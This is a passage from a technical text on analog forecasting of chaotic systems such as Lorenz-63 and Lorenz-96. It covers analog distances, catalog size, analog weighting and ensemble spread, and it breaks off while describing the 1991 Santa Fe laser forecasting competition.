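Van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years for a hemispheric match came from this reasoning. If α were 0.1, for example, a match in about 32 degrees of freedom would require 10³⁰ years of daily maps. Lorenz's 3,650 maps would be enough for only three degrees of freedom, even if all the maps were independent. Lorenz himself estimated that finding a pair half as far apart as the average would take 140 years of maps, which suggests a similarly high dimension. A record that long would supply roughly 300 million comparable pairs, or about 2²⁸, so the power law gives a dimension near 28. This figure is very rough, because the law strictly applies only to small distances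 and half the average distance is not small.

The wait for an analog also varies widely, for two reasons. The first is luck. For strongly chaotic systems, return times to a small region follow an exponential distribution, and *Poincare recurrences and transient chaos in systems with leaks* (2008) finds that generic chaotic systems come close to it after an initial irregular period. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, and one wait in twenty is longer than three times the mean, which is equivalent to van den Dool's factor of 3.

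The second reason is that the system visits some parts of its attractor far more often than others. In a 1998 study that included return times on Lorenz-63, C. Nicolis found that the scatter of return times can be very large compared with their mean and differs strongly between regions. A catalog long enough for the typical state may be far too short for an unusual one, and the unusual states are often the ones forecasters most want to predict. The wind-tunnel record has the same problem with its bursts.

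### How far away the k-th analog is

In practice, a forecaster has a catalog of fixed size and wants to know how good its analogs will be. To answer this, Platzer and colleagues derived the probability distribution of r_k, the distance from the present state to its k-th nearest analog.

They measure distance in units that make the probability of a ball of radius r equal to r^d. A catalog of N independent states then has on average Nr^d members inside the ball, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare independent events. For the k-th analog to lie between r and r + dr, there must be exactly k − 1 analogs inside the ball and one in the thin shell around it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the density

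p_k(r) = d N r^(d−1) · (Nr^d)^(k−1)/(k − 1)! · e^(−Nr^d)

The mean distance is Γ(k + 1/d)/(N^(1/d) Γ(k)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. A good approximation is

mean of r_k ≈ (k/N)^(1/d)

with a standard deviation of about 1/(d√k) times the mean. With a catalog of 10,000 independent states, the approximations give these values:

| Dimension d | Analog k | Mean distance | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
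|---|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 1 | 0.011 | 49% |
| 2.06 | 40 | 0.069 | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.58 | 2% |

The approximation is least accurate for the nearest analog, for which the exact means are 0.010 and 0.38.

At a dimension of 2.06, the nearest analog is excellent and the 40th is six times farther away. At a dimension of 10, the nearest is already poor and the 40th is only 1.4 times farther away. Increasing the number of analogs, K, therefore sacrifices relatively little closeness in high dimension. The small scatter also means that a forecaster in ten dimensions can't expect to find a close match by luck.

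Multiplying these distances by a scale factor, which varies over the attractor, converts them into a system's own units. At one state of Lorenz-63, Platzer and colleagues found a scale factor of 28.2 and a local dimension of 1.95. The nearest of 10,000 analogs would then be about 0.25 away. Finding an analog within 0.012, the distance in the earlier worked example, would require nearly 4 million independent states.

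They tested the distribution by drawing 600 catalogs at each of three sizes from a billion-point Lorenz-63 trajectory. After rescaling, the measured distances agreed with the theory at all three sizes. The theory also held when they matched only the variable x, for which the observed dimension was close to 1, as expected for a single variable.

### Two catalogs with the same density

If distance is what matters, systems of different dimension should be about equally easy to forecast when their analogs are equally close. In the published version of their study, Platzer and colleagues tested this on Lorenz-96 rings with 12 and 20 variables, whose dimensions they estimated at about 8 and 12. Their 20-variable ring had almost twice the dimension that Cecconi and colleagues measured at a forcing of 5.

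Platzer and colleagues chose the catalogs so that N^(1/d), which they call the catalog density, was about 3.5 for both rings. This took 1,000 time units of data for the smaller ring and 100,000 for the larger, so raising the dimension by half required a catalog 100 times longer. They added measurement noise equal to 1 percent of the typical distance between two random states, and forecast with a weighted average of the successors of the nearest analogs.

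The errors in the two rings were similar, between 15 and 40 percent of the typical distance between random states. Climatology would have an error of about 71 percent on the same scale. The catalogs were deliberately sparse, so the errors were large even at short lead times. The experiment supports the claim that catalog density largely controls forecast error, but it covers only two systems at one density, and the errors also depended on lead time and the number of analogs.

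The same relation limits how many dimensions of a state a forecaster can match. For the K-th analog to lie within ε, (K/N)^(1/d) must be less than ε, so d must be less than ln(N/K)/ln(1/ε). If a catalog of 10,000 states allows ten dimensions when only one analog is needed, it allows only about 6.5 when 25 analogs must lie within the same distance. Forecasters therefore often compress a weather map into a few leading patterns before they search for analogs, and ignore whatever those patterns leave out.

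### How the forecast horizon grows with the catalog

The typical distance to an analog can now replace δ₀ in the formula for the predictability time. With distances in the same rescaled units, and with the k-th analog as the starting error,

T ≈ (1/λ) [ln Δ + (1/d) ln(N/k)]

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the catalog size. A catalog ten times larger adds

ln(10)/(dλ)

For Lorenz-63, with dimension d = 2.06 and Lyapunov exponent λ = 0.9056, each tenfold increase in catalog size extends the forecast by about 1.2 time units, slightly more than one Lyapunov time. For Lorenz-96 at F = 8, the gain shrinks as the number of variables grows. It is about 2.1 time units with 5 variables (d = 2.8, λ = 0.4), but only 0.3 with 10 variables (d = 6.5, λ = 1.1).

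Extending the forecast by one Lyapunov time requires a starting error smaller by a factor of e, and therefore a catalog larger by a factor of e^d. That factor is about 8 for Lorenz-63, 22 for the 21-variable ring at F = 5, 735 for the 20-variable ring, and 22,000 for a system with ten dimensions.

The catalog must also exceed a minimum size before its forecasts are useful for any length of time. With 10,000 states and an error tolerance of 0.1, the nearest Lorenz-63 analog starts with an error of 0.011 and stays within the tolerance for about 2.2 Lyapunov times. In ten dimensions, with the same number of states, the nearest analog starts with an error of 0.40, which already exceeds the tolerance. The catalog would need 10 billion states to reduce the starting error to 0.1, and more than that to keep the forecast within the tolerance for any length of time.

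This formula is a heuristic with the same limits as the predictability-time formula, which matter most in high dimension, where the starting errors are large. It also uses an average distance, treats d as constant over the attractor, and assumes that the forecast copies or averages successors. A method that corrects for the mismatch between the analogs and the present state may gain more from the same catalog.

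### Return times measured on Lorenz-63

The waits that Popovich measured test part of the heuristic, namely how the distance to an analog shrinks as the record grows, but not how the error grows afterward. The wait grew by a factor of about 2.7 each time the tolerance was halved, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4 instead of 2.05. If that lower exponent held everywhere, a tenfold longer record would add 1.8 time units to the horizon, not 1.2. In a separate test with 60 reference points on a trajectory of 120,000 steps, Popovich found an exponent of 1.79, and another set of points gave 1.96. These values imply gains of 1.4 and 1.3 time units, much closer to the heuristic.

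The coarsest tolerances cause part of the shortfall. The trajectory enters a very large ball almost every time it circles a wing, so the wait cannot fall much below the orbital period, which flattens the slope.

The sampling rate also affects how quickly the wait grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. A trajectory takes a time proportional to ε to cross a ball of radius ε. The fraction of time it spends in the ball is proportional to ε^d and equals the number of passes per unit time multiplied by the duration of each pass, so the number of passes per unit time is proportional to ε^(d−1). When several samples fall within one pass, the wait between separate passes grows with an exponent of d − 1, or 1.05 for Lorenz-63. When the system crosses the ball in less than one sampling step, the exponent is d, or 2.05. Popovich places the Lorenz measurements in the second regime, but their exponent of 1.4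 lies between the two values, so the measurements at larger tolerances may belong partly to the first.

Finely sampled records can provide somewhat closer analogs than their number of independent states suggests, because the forecaster can pick the closest moment within each pass. This lowers the dimension that determines the required catalog size by one, which is a large reduction for Lorenz-63 but almost nothing for the atmosphere.

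Popovich's main aim is to compare analogs with state observers, which are algorithms, such as the Kalman filter, that keep a running estimate of the state and correct it with each new measurement. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, Popovich estimates that finding an analog takes 2.0 × 10¹² steps, while the observer needs 107, a ratio of about 19 billion.

These two numbers measure different things. The analog's tolerance is the distance between two states, while the observer's is the relative error in the gain, the weight that the filter gives to each new measurement. The gain can settle to within a millionth of its final value while the filter's estimate of the state remains much less accurate, for instance if the measurements are noisy or the fitted model is imperfect. Popovich acknowledges this mismatch and says that the comparison uses each method's own tolerance. The 107 steps also exclude the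 data needed to fit the observer's model.

The figure for the analog is also an extrapolation, equal to 10⁶ raised to the power 2.05 with no constant factor. The measured wait at the finest tolerance, 0.05 standard deviations of x, was 1,636 steps. Extending that wait with the same exponent gives about 7 × 10¹² steps, while using the exponent of 1.4 from the measured waits gives about 10¹⁰. Waiting for an analog that close is hopeless on any of these estimates, but the ratio of 19 billion has little meaning as a measure of relative forecasting skill.

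### Estimating the dimension from the record

All these calculations require d, which for a real system the forecaster usually has to estimate from the same catalog. One method, which Platzer and colleagues take from earlier work, uses the distances to the K nearest analogs. In high dimension these distances are close together, so the average of ln(r_K/r_k) is small, and its reciprocal estimates d. Applied to 100 states of Lorenz-63 with 150 analogs, the method gave estimates with a mean of 2.03 to 2.04 and a standard deviation of 0.26. With that many analogs, estimates from perfect data would still scatter by about 0.17, so most of the variation may not reflect real differences between states.

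The same paper applies the method to five years of hourly winds off Brittany, from a weather model that also uses observations. The state was the wind at 8,190 points over the sea. The estimated dimension averaged about 13, with most values between 7 and 19. The record has roughly 40,000 hours, but because the wind changes little from one hour to the next, the paper estimates that it contains only 1,500 to 3,000 independent states. With 2,000 such states and 13 dimensions, the formula for mean distance gives 0.56 for the nearest analog and 0.74 for the 40th. The true dimension may well be higher, because analogs this distant give poor estimates of it.

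The catalog needed to estimate an attractor's dimension grows exponentially with that dimension, as does the catalog needed to find an analog. Cecconi and colleagues cite a rule that a reliable estimate of dimension d needs about 42^d states, or 130 million for five dimensions and 5.5 billion for six. They add that many researchers in the 1980s overlooked this requirement and published misleading claims of simple dynamics. Popovich uses a different rule, under which a record of N values cannot support an estimate above 2 log₁₀ N, so the limit for 10,000 values is 8. A standard estimation procedure also returned about 8 for records of 1,000 to 16,000 values of random noise, which has no low-dimensional attractor.

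A direct test is whether analogs can predict the record. Popovich compares the error of an analog forecast on the record with its error on scrambled copies, which keep the strength of each frequency but randomize the timing. Scrambling raised the error by a factor of about 17 for Lorenz-63 and left it unchanged for random noise. The monthly sunspot record, with 3,330 values, has an estimated dimension of 2.26, which would make good analogs easy to find, but scrambling it raised the error by a factor of only 1.2.

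## Building and weighting an ensemble: the three-variable Lorenz model

Given a catalog, the forecaster has to decide how many analogs to use, how to weight them and how to turn their successors into a forecast. These choices can matter as much as the catalog. In the small Lorenz-63 example below, one way of combining four analogs gives an error almost 90 times smaller than another.

In 2017 Lguensat, Tandeo and colleagues, in *The Analog Data Assimilation*, compared three ways of combining analogs. All three give the k-th analog a weight ω_k, with the weights adding up to 1. Write μ₀ for the weighted mean of the analogs and μ_t for the weighted mean of their successors. The forecasts of x(t) are then

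- locally constant: μ_t
- locally incremental: x(0) + (μ_t − μ₀)
- locally linear: μ_t + S · (x(0) − μ₀)

The locally constant forecast averages the successors. The incremental forecast adds the analogs' average change to the present state. The linear forecast regresses the successors on the analogs, and S is the matrix of fitted slopes. If S is zero, the linear forecast becomes the locally constant one, and if S is the identity matrix, it becomes the incremental one. The three forecasts therefore differ only in how they correct for the gap between the analogs' mean and the present state.

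Each method also produces an ensemble. In the constant method, the members are the analogs' successors. In the incremental method, each member is the present state plus one analog's change. In the linear method, each member is the forecast plus one analog's residual from the regression. The weighted covariance of the members describes the forecast's spread.

### A worked example with four analogs

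Suppose the present state is (4, 7, 14) and the lead time is 0.05. The catalog supplies these four analogs, with successors that follow from the Lorenz-63 equations:

| Analog | Distance | Weight | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.1, 7.2, 13.9) | 0.245 | 0.41 | (5.937, 10.260, 14.213) |
| (4.2, 6.9, 14.2) | 0.300 | 0.30 | (5.875, 9.923, 14.405) |
| (3.8, 7.2, 14.2) | 0.346 | 0.23 | (5.705, 10.037, 14.345) |
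| (4.3, 7.4, 14.1) | 0.510 | 0.06 | (6.153, 10.527, 14.530) |

A Gaussian kernel gives an analog at distance r a weight proportional to exp(−(r/h)²), where the bandwidth h is the median of the four distances, 0.323.

The weighted mean of the analogs is (4.07, 7.12, 14.07), which differs from the present state by (0.07, 0.12, 0.07), a distance of 0.16. The constant forecast is the weighted mean of the successors. Subtracting the difference from that mean gives the incremental forecast.

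For the linear forecast, the regression fits an intercept and three slopes for each variable. Four analogs are just enough to determine these, so the fit is exact. The forecast equals the sum of the successors weighted by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4, because the same weights applied to the analogs give exactly (4, 7, 14).

| Forecast | State at lead 0.05 | Error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (5.88, 10.12, 14.32) | 0.221 | 0.232 |
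| Incremental | (5.80, 10.00, 14.25) | 0.069 | 0.153 |
| Linear | (5.78, 9.97, 14.19) | 0.003 | 0 |
| True outcome | (5.78, 9.97, 14.19) | | |

The error is the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true outcome, and the spread is the square root of the sum of the three variances. Copying the nearest analog's successor would have given an error of 0.33. The linear ensemble has no spread because its exact fit leaves no residuals, but its forecast is still slightly wrong.

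### Which errors each forecast removes

Platzer and colleagues, in their 2020 analysis of local dynamics, explain this ranking with a Taylor expansion. To leading order, a successor's error is the Jacobian J times the initial mismatch, plus a term D if the catalog comes from a system with slightly different dynamics, such as an imperfect model:

a_k(t) − x(t) ≈ D + J · (a_k(0) − x(0))

Here D is the difference between the two systems' flow maps at the present state. The weighted average of this expression is the error of the constant forecast. Including the correction S · (x(0) − μ₀) gives the error of all three:

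forecast error ≈ D + (J − S) · (μ₀ − x(0))

The constant forecast has S = 0, so the Jacobian J acts on the whole mismatch. In the incremental forecast, J − I replaces J. Over a very short lead time the system hardly moves, so J is close to I and the mismatch term nearly vanishes. The linear forecast estimates J from the analogs. If the estimate is good, the first-order mismatch term disappears, leaving only smaller terms that depend on the curvature of the flow map and the squared distances to the analogs.

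None of the three removes D. If the catalog in the example had come from a Lorenz-63 system with σ = 9 instead of 10, every successor's x, and therefore all three forecasts of x, would be about 0.15 too low. Correcting this requires outside knowledge of how the two systems differ.

The incremental forecast can be worse than the constant one where the flow contracts strongly. If the flow multiplies small differences in some direction by a factor g over the lead time, the constant forecast's error in that direction is g times the initial mismatch, and the incremental forecast's is g − 1 times. The incremental forecast is therefore better only when g is above one half. Lorenz-63's most negative Lyapunov exponent is −14.57, so differences in the contracting direction halve in 0.048 time units on average. At this average rate, the constant forecast is better in that direction for longer lead times.

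The constant forecast is also weak when the present state lies at the edge of the catalog. With positive weights, an average of successors can never be more extreme than the most extreme successor. The analogs of an unusual state tend to be more ordinary than the state itself, so the forecast is biased toward ordinary states. Incremental and linear forecasts can go beyond the recorded range, which makes them more suitable for extremes, but they can also produce states that the system would never reach.

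### What the regression can learn about the Jacobian

The regression can estimate J only along directions in which the analogs differ from one another. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the analogs minus their mean, Y the matrix of successors and Ω the diagonal matrix of weights. Weighted least squares then gives the slopes, in transposed form, as

Sᵀ = (XᵀΩX)⁻¹ XᵀΩY

If all the analogs lie in a plane, XᵀΩX has no inverse. The data show how differences within the plane evolve, but not how differences perpendicular to it evolve, so infinitely many matrices S fit equally well. Adding more analogs from the same plane doesn't help.

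Lorenz-63 comes close to this case because its attractor is locally almost a flat sheet. Platzer and colleagues estimated the Jacobian at 10,000 states, using 40 analogs each, a lead time of 0.01 and a catalog 100,000 time units long. They measured how flat each set of analogs was by its condition number, the ratio between its widest and narrowest extent. The errors in S were largest where the condition numbers were largest. When they compared the two matrices only along the two directions the analogs spanned, the estimates were much more precise and varied less.

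Poorly estimated slopes perpendicular to the sheet do not necessarily make the forecast inaccurate. The slopes multiply x(0) − μ₀, which has almost no component in that direction because the present state also lies on the attractor. However, measurement noise can create such a component, and an ill-conditioned regression may then amplify it greatly.

### Nine analogs for eight variables

A forecast can also use too few analogs. Platzer and colleagues tested this on an eight-variable Lorenz-96 ring with F = 8, using nine analogs for each forecast and a lead time of 0.05. Subtracting the mean from nine analogs leaves eight independent differences to determine eight slopes, so nine is the minimum the regression needs, although they describe it as one more than the minimum.

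They compared plain regression with two remedies. One finds the principal components of the analogs, the directions in which they vary most, and keeps enough of them to account for 95 percent of the variance, so the regression has fewer slopes to fit. The other forecasts each variable separately from its own present value and those of two neighbors on each side. This coordinate-by-coordinate method needs a separate analog search for every variable, but each regression has only five slopes.

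In an example from Platzer and colleagues, the root-mean-square error of the estimated Jacobian was 2.659 with plain regression, 0.193 with principal components and 0.095 coordinate by coordinate. The last two methods avoid the near-singular inversion. At such a short lead, the true Jacobian is close to the identity, so using the identity, as the incremental forecast does, would typically give an error of roughly 0.14, lower than that of the principal-component method. That method does worse because it assigns a slope of zero to every direction it discards, where a slope near one would be much closer.

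The example is also especially bad for plain regression. Over 20,000 test states, the errors of plain regression varied widely, and it produced very precise estimates, with errors below about 0.005, more often than the coordinate-by-coordinate method. Principal components prevented large errors but also ruled out very precise estimates. The coordinate-by-coordinate method was the most accurate on average. Its remaining error comes partly from variables more than two places away, whose influence grows with the square of the lead time and so is small at short leads.

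Lguensat and colleagues, who call these "local analogs", tested them on a ring of 40 variables. A search over all 40 mostly returned poor matches. Compared with that search, local analogs improved the constant forecast at every lead time, the incremental forecast up to about 0.25 time units, and the linear forecast, the most accurate of the three, up to about 0.5. They assigned states at random to the catalog and the test set. If those states came from one continuous run, many test states would have had near-identical neighbors in the catalog from a moment before or after. A Theiler window would have excluded these neighbors. They would help the search over all 40 variables most, so the crossovers at 0.25 and 0.5 may not apply to a forecaster who has only past data.

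### Constructed analogs

In 1994, Huug van den Dool addressed the shortage of good analogs differently. The forecaster builds an analog as a weighted sum of past states, instead of searching for a single past state close to the present, and applies the same weights to their successors. The weights, which may be negative, are chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to x(0). This makes μ₀ − x(0) nearly zero in the formula for the constant forecast's error, which nearly eliminates the error it causes.

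The four-analog example used a constructed analog, whose weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4 reproduce the present state exactly, although no analog is closer to it than 0.245. Michael Tippett and Timothy DelSole showed in 2013 that constructed analogs are equivalent to a linear forecast with equal regression weights. When the analogs outnumber the slopes and intercept to fit, many sets of weights reproduce x(0), and ordinary least squares gives the set with the smallest sum of squares.

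That sum determines how much noise gets into the forecast. If each successor carries independent noise with variance s², their weighted sum has noise variance s²Σω_k². For the constructed weights in the example, Σω_k² is exactly 1, so the linear forecast removes the mismatch but is as noisy as a single successor. For the Gaussian weights, Σω_k² is 0.31.

Constructing an analog also relies on the flow map being nearly linear over the region that the past states cover. This is a reasonable assumption for Lorenz-63 at short leads with a good catalog. States drawn from all over the attractor could be combined to match any present state, but the same combination of their successors would be of little use as a forecast.

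### Gaussian weights and their bandwidth

The simplest choice is to give all K analogs equal weight. A kernel instead gives less weight to more distant analogs, and its bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A very small bandwidth leaves only the nearest analog with any weight, while a very large one makes the weights equal. *Data-driven prediction strategies for low-frequency patterns of North Pacific climate variability* (2015) treats the weights as probabilities assigned to the recorded outcomes.

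Weights also make the forecast smoother. With one analog, a tiny change in the present state can change which past state is nearest and make the forecast jump. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) points out that a continuous kernel over the whole catalog removes these jumps. Keeping only the K nearest analogs brings back small jumps, because the K-th analog still has some weight when another replaces it. Zhao and Giannakis, in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels* (2014), found that kernel-weighted ensembles had significantly higher skill than a single analog, both in a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere and in the North Pacific of a full climate model.

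Lguensat and colleagues used 50 analogs and set the bandwidth from their median distance, so that it narrows where the catalog is dense and widens where it is sparse. As printed, their formula divides the squared distance by the median rather than by its square, which makes the weights depend on the units of measurement. If the median distance were 0.01, for example, an analog at that distance would get 99 percent of the weight of a perfect match, and the kernel would weight most analogs almost equally. Dividing by the square of the median, as in the worked example, avoids this.

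The noise formula also shows how many analogs a weighted forecast is really using. An equal-weight average of K successors has noise variance s²/K, so a weighted one is as noisy as an equal-weight average of

K_eff = 1/Σω_k²

successors. This is the effective ensemble size. In the example it is 3.2 out of 4.

The effective size of a large ensemble depends on the attractor's dimension, d. The k-th analog's distance grows roughly as k^(1/d), which with a median bandwidth gives an effective size of about 76 percent of K in two dimensions. Compared with equal weights, the Gaussian kernel then reduces the error from a random mismatch by about 22 percent and the error from curvature by about 31 percent, but raises the noise by about 15 percent. In ten dimensions the effective size is about 97 percent of K, because the analogs are all at nearly the same distance and the kernel gives them nearly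 equal weights.

### Why a large K does more harm in low dimension

Averaging more analogs reduces variance but increases bias, because the added analogs are farther from the target state. In their study of analog distances, Platzer and colleagues argue that the bias increases more when the dimension is low. Setting the bandwidth to the median distance doesn't prevent this, because the median distance grows as K^(1/d).

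A short calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose the analogs scatter evenly around the present state, out to a distance r_K. Their mean then misses the present state by about r_K/√K, which is proportional to K^(1/d − 1/2). The curvature of the flow map adds an error proportional to r_K², or K^(2/d), which averaging does not reduce. For a fixed catalog, raising K from 10 to 40 multiplies each quantity as follows:

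| Quantity | d = 2.06 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the K-th analog | 1.96 | 1.15 |
| Mismatch of the mean | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Error from curvature | 3.84 | 1.32 |
| Noise in the averaged successors | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On Lorenz-63, 40 analogs give almost the same mismatch as 10 but nearly four times the curvature error, so with clean data there is little reason to use more analogs than the forecast method requires. In ten dimensions, using 40 analogs instead of 10 cuts the mismatch almost in half and increases the curvature error only modestly. If the analogs are not evenly scattered, part of the mismatch is systematic and averaging does not remove it, which makes a large K less attractive in any dimension.

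The linear forecast changes the balance because it removes most of the mismatch but needs enough analogs to fit its slopes. *A Model-Based Approach for Analog Spatio-Temporal Dynamic Forecasting* (2015) notes that George Sugihara and Robert May used one more analog than the number of delay coordinates, the fewest that can enclose a point. That number is also the minimum for fitting an intercept and a full set of slopes, but it leaves no residuals for estimating the uncertainty, as the worked example shows.

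### What observational noise changes

Noise in the present measurement adds to the initial error of any forecast, even one made with perfect equations. Noise in the catalog has further effects that depend on how the forecaster uses the analogs.

Measurement noise limits how close a match can look. If the noise in each of Lorenz-63's three variables has standard deviation s, and both the catalog and the present measurement contain it, the noise adds 6s² to the average squared distance between two states. With s = 0.1, two measurements of the same true state would typically be 0.245 apart. Once the true distances are well below this, a larger catalog yields few better matches, because noise obscures which analogs are closest. Distance-based weights lose much of their value for the same reason.

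Noise in the successors averages out as the effective ensemble size grows, which favors a larger K, even on Lorenz-63. The best K depends on whether noise or curvature contributes more to the error, and the forecaster can find it by testing several values on a part of the record held out of the catalog.

Regression treats the analogs as exact, so noise in them pulls the fitted slopes toward zero. In one dimension, if the noise variance equals the variance of the true analog states, the fitted slope is half its true value. This moves the linear forecast partway back toward the constant one. Using analogs from a wider region reduces the noise relative to their spread but increases the curvature error. The incremental forecast fits no slopes, so it avoids this problem. Lguensat and colleagues judged it the most robust to noise when they used the three methods inside a filter.

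### Does the spread measure uncertainty?

The spread of the constant ensemble starts from the scatter of the analogs. If P₀ is their covariance matrix, the covariance of their successors is approximately

P_t ≈ J P₀ Jᵀ

Platzer and colleagues show in the 2020 paper that the Jacobian that stretches the mismatch between an analog and the present state also stretches the ensemble, so the spread grows in the same directions as the mismatch and is larger where the dynamics are more unstable. The spread can also shrink, since Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999) proved in *Uncertainty Dynamics and Predictability in Chaotic Systems* that the Lorenz attractor has regions where every sufficiently small uncertainty decreases for a time.

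The size of the spread is harder to justify. The initial spread comes from the distances to the analogs, which depend on the catalog and on K, not on how well the forecaster knows the present state. If the present state is known exactly, the analogs scatter evenly around it, and curvature is negligible, the error of their mean is about 1/√K of the spread. With 50 analogs, the spread is then about seven times too large. The spread and the error were almost equal in the worked example, but it used only four analogs, and their mean lay well to one side of the present state.

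If the present state is uncertain, the ensemble's initial spread should reflect that uncertainty. In *When Does the Lorenz 1963 Model Exhibit the Signal-To-Noise Paradox?*, Mayer, Düsterhus and Baehr found that the reliability of ensemble forecasts on Lorenz-63 depends on the ratio between the initial spread and the observational uncertainty. Any over- or underconfidence increased with lead time until predictability was lost. This suggests choosing K so that the spread of the analogs is about as large as the measurement error, if the catalog is dense enough.

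The linear ensemble is more likely to be overconfident. Its residuals reflect curvature and noise but not the uncertainty in the fitted slopes. They are also too small because the regression is fitted to the same analogs. With equal weights and 50 analogs, fitting four coefficients per variable makes the residual variance about 8 percent too low. With nine analogs in eight dimensions, the residuals are zero.

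None of the methods produces an ensemble spread that reflects the wrong-dynamics term D, because D shifts every member by the same amount to leading order.

At longer lead times, the mean and covariance may also be a poor summary, because a Lorenz-63 ensemble can split, with some members staying on one wing of the attractor while others cross to the other. The mean then falls between the two groups, where the system may rarely or never go. The weighted successors still show both possibilities.

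### Comparison with ensembles of model runs

A forecaster who has the model equations can produce an ensemble by adding small perturbations to the estimated present state and integrating each version. If the perturbations follow the distribution of the measurement error, the initial spread has the right size. An analog forecaster can use only the past states in the catalog.

Researchers disputed how to choose those perturbations in the 1990s, when weather centers had the computing power for only a few dozen runs. The centers perturbed the state mainly in directions in which errors grew rapidly in their models. Anderson (1997), in *The Impact of Dynamical Constraints on the Selection of Initial Conditions*, tested this practice on two three-variable systems with a perfect model. Restricting the directions did not change the error of the ensemble mean, but it made the forecasts of spread worse.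 In a linear system, the spread forecasts get worse because the restricted ensemble has no spread in the directions it leaves out, although the true state may differ from the estimate in those directions too.

Analog ensembles are also restricted, since all their members lie on the attractor. Anderson's objection applies to them less strongly, because the true state lies there too. Random perturbations can place some members off the attractor, where the true state cannot be. Anderson's ensembles have another advantage, though, because their perturbations come in opposite pairs, which makes their initial mean exactly the observed state. The mean of an analog ensemble seldom equals the observed state, and the incremental and linear forecasts have to correct for the difference.

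Forecast errors can also come from wrong equations. In *Probabilistic comparison of the information in the rainfall field*, Atencia and Zawadzki used Lorenz-63 to compare these errors with those from a wrong starting state. Their imperfect model started from the exact state but had σ changed from 10 to 9.995, ρ from 28 to 27.5 and β from 8/3 to 8.02/3. They represented an analog by using the exact parameters and a slightly wrong starting state. Even after they reduced the parameter errors, the imperfect model's error did not grow exponentially as the analog's did.

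Platzer and colleagues' expansion explains the difference at short leads. The analog starts with an error equal to its distance from the present state, while the imperfect model starts with no error and then accumulates it, at first in proportion to time. At the state (4, 7, 14), these parameter changes alter the rate of change by about 2 units per time unit, almost entirely through ρ. The nearest of 10,000 analogs is typically about 0.25 away. If we ignore how the dynamics stretch both errors, the model's error would exceed that distance after about 0.12 time units. After that, a mediocre analog from a correct record could be more useful than a model that starts from the exact state but has a 2 percent error in one parameter.

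Atencia and Zawadzki used the experiment to question whether analogs must match the present state to within observational error, as van den Dool had required. The challenge is fair because a model forecast has errors too. But each method in their comparison has an advantage it would lack in real forecasting, where the model starts from an uncertain state and the catalog may come from a system whose dynamics have changed.

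Model error also affects the spread. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) reports that many approaches to operational weather and climate ensembles produce spread that grows more slowly than the forecast error. One likely reason is that members sharing the same faulty equations make some of the same mistakes.

In *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, Platzer and Chapron (2025) made a more direct comparison using a version of Lorenz-63 with random terms that represent small-scale motions. These terms make the future uncertain even when the three variables are known exactly. Platzer and Chapron compared an ideal ensemble of 50 runs, all started from the true state but given different random terms, with 50 analogs from a catalog up to 7,008 time units long. A third ensemble started from the analogs' positions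 but used the true random terms, which isolated the effect of the initial mismatch.

At very short leads, the analog ensemble was too wide because its members started at different points, while those of the ideal ensemble all started at the same point. In the illustrated case, the two ensembles were similar by a lead of 0.1. Averaged over 1,000 starting states, the analog ensemble's spread was too large at first but then grew much like the ideal ensemble's.

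Their measure of spread, the square root of the covariance matrix's determinant, is proportional to the volume that the ensemble fills. This can be misleading on a nearly flat attractor. In ordinary Lorenz-63, any small volume shrinks to about a quarter of its size in 0.1 time units, even if the ensemble is stretching rapidly in one direction. The sum of the variances would be a better measure of the forecast's uncertainty.

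The balance between the two sources of uncertainty also varied over the attractor. At a lead of 0.06, the random terms dominated where z was below 20. The initial mismatch dominated at the borders of the wings, where recorded states are sparse and the analogs more distant. A wide analog ensemble may thus indicate an unpredictable state or merely a poorly sampled one. The distances to the analogs, already known from the search, help to distinguish the two.

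## Forecasting from one measured variable: the Santa Fe laser record

In the Lorenz-63 tests, the forecaster usually had all three variables and a catalog as long as the experiment required. Measurements of real systems are seldom that complete. In 1991 the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, opened a forecasting competition whose best-known task supplied a short record of a single variable. According to Gershenfeld and Weigend (1993), new techniques such as delay coordinates and neural networks were giving unreliable results, and the competition was meant to make them easier to compare with older methods by having researchers try them all on the same data.

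### The laser task

Entrants received 1,000 readings of the brightness of an ammonia laser and had to predict the next 100. The organizers withheld the continuation and the physical origin of the data. According to *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024), the readings came from an experiment that tried to reproduce Lorenz-like chaos in a laser. The brightness oscillates with a period of seven or eight readings. The oscillations grow steadily, collapse to a small size, and grow again.

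Smith (1993), in *Does a Meeting in Santa Fe Imply Chaos?*, describes several obstacles. The record contains only two collapses, so the catalog has very few analogs for the hardest event to predict. The readings are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the sensor saturated at 255, often just before a collapse, so different states can have the same reading. Brightness is the square of the electric field, so it is the same whether the field is positive or negative.

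The entries included nearest-neighbor forecasts, piecewise linear interpolation, linear filters and several kinds of neural network. One entrant searched for analogs by eye, plotting stretches of the record on tracing paper and sliding them over one another to find the best match for the last 21 readings.

### Wan's network and Sauer's local fits

Eric Wan of Stanford University won with a neural network, and Tim Sauer came second with a locally linear forecast. The scores below are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the true readings, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always predicting the average scores 1.

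*Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines* (Wan, 1994) describes a network in which each connection takes a weighted sum of its recent inputs. The network had 1,105 adjustable parameters, more than the number of readings available to fit them. Wan trained it to predict one reading ahead, then fed each prediction back in as the next input. Larger networks were better at predicting one step ahead but often worse when run on their own output. Wan therefore chose among networks by their long forecasts, including some that started near reading 550 to check whether the network would predict a collapse at reading 600. That collapse was in the training data, so this was not an independent test.

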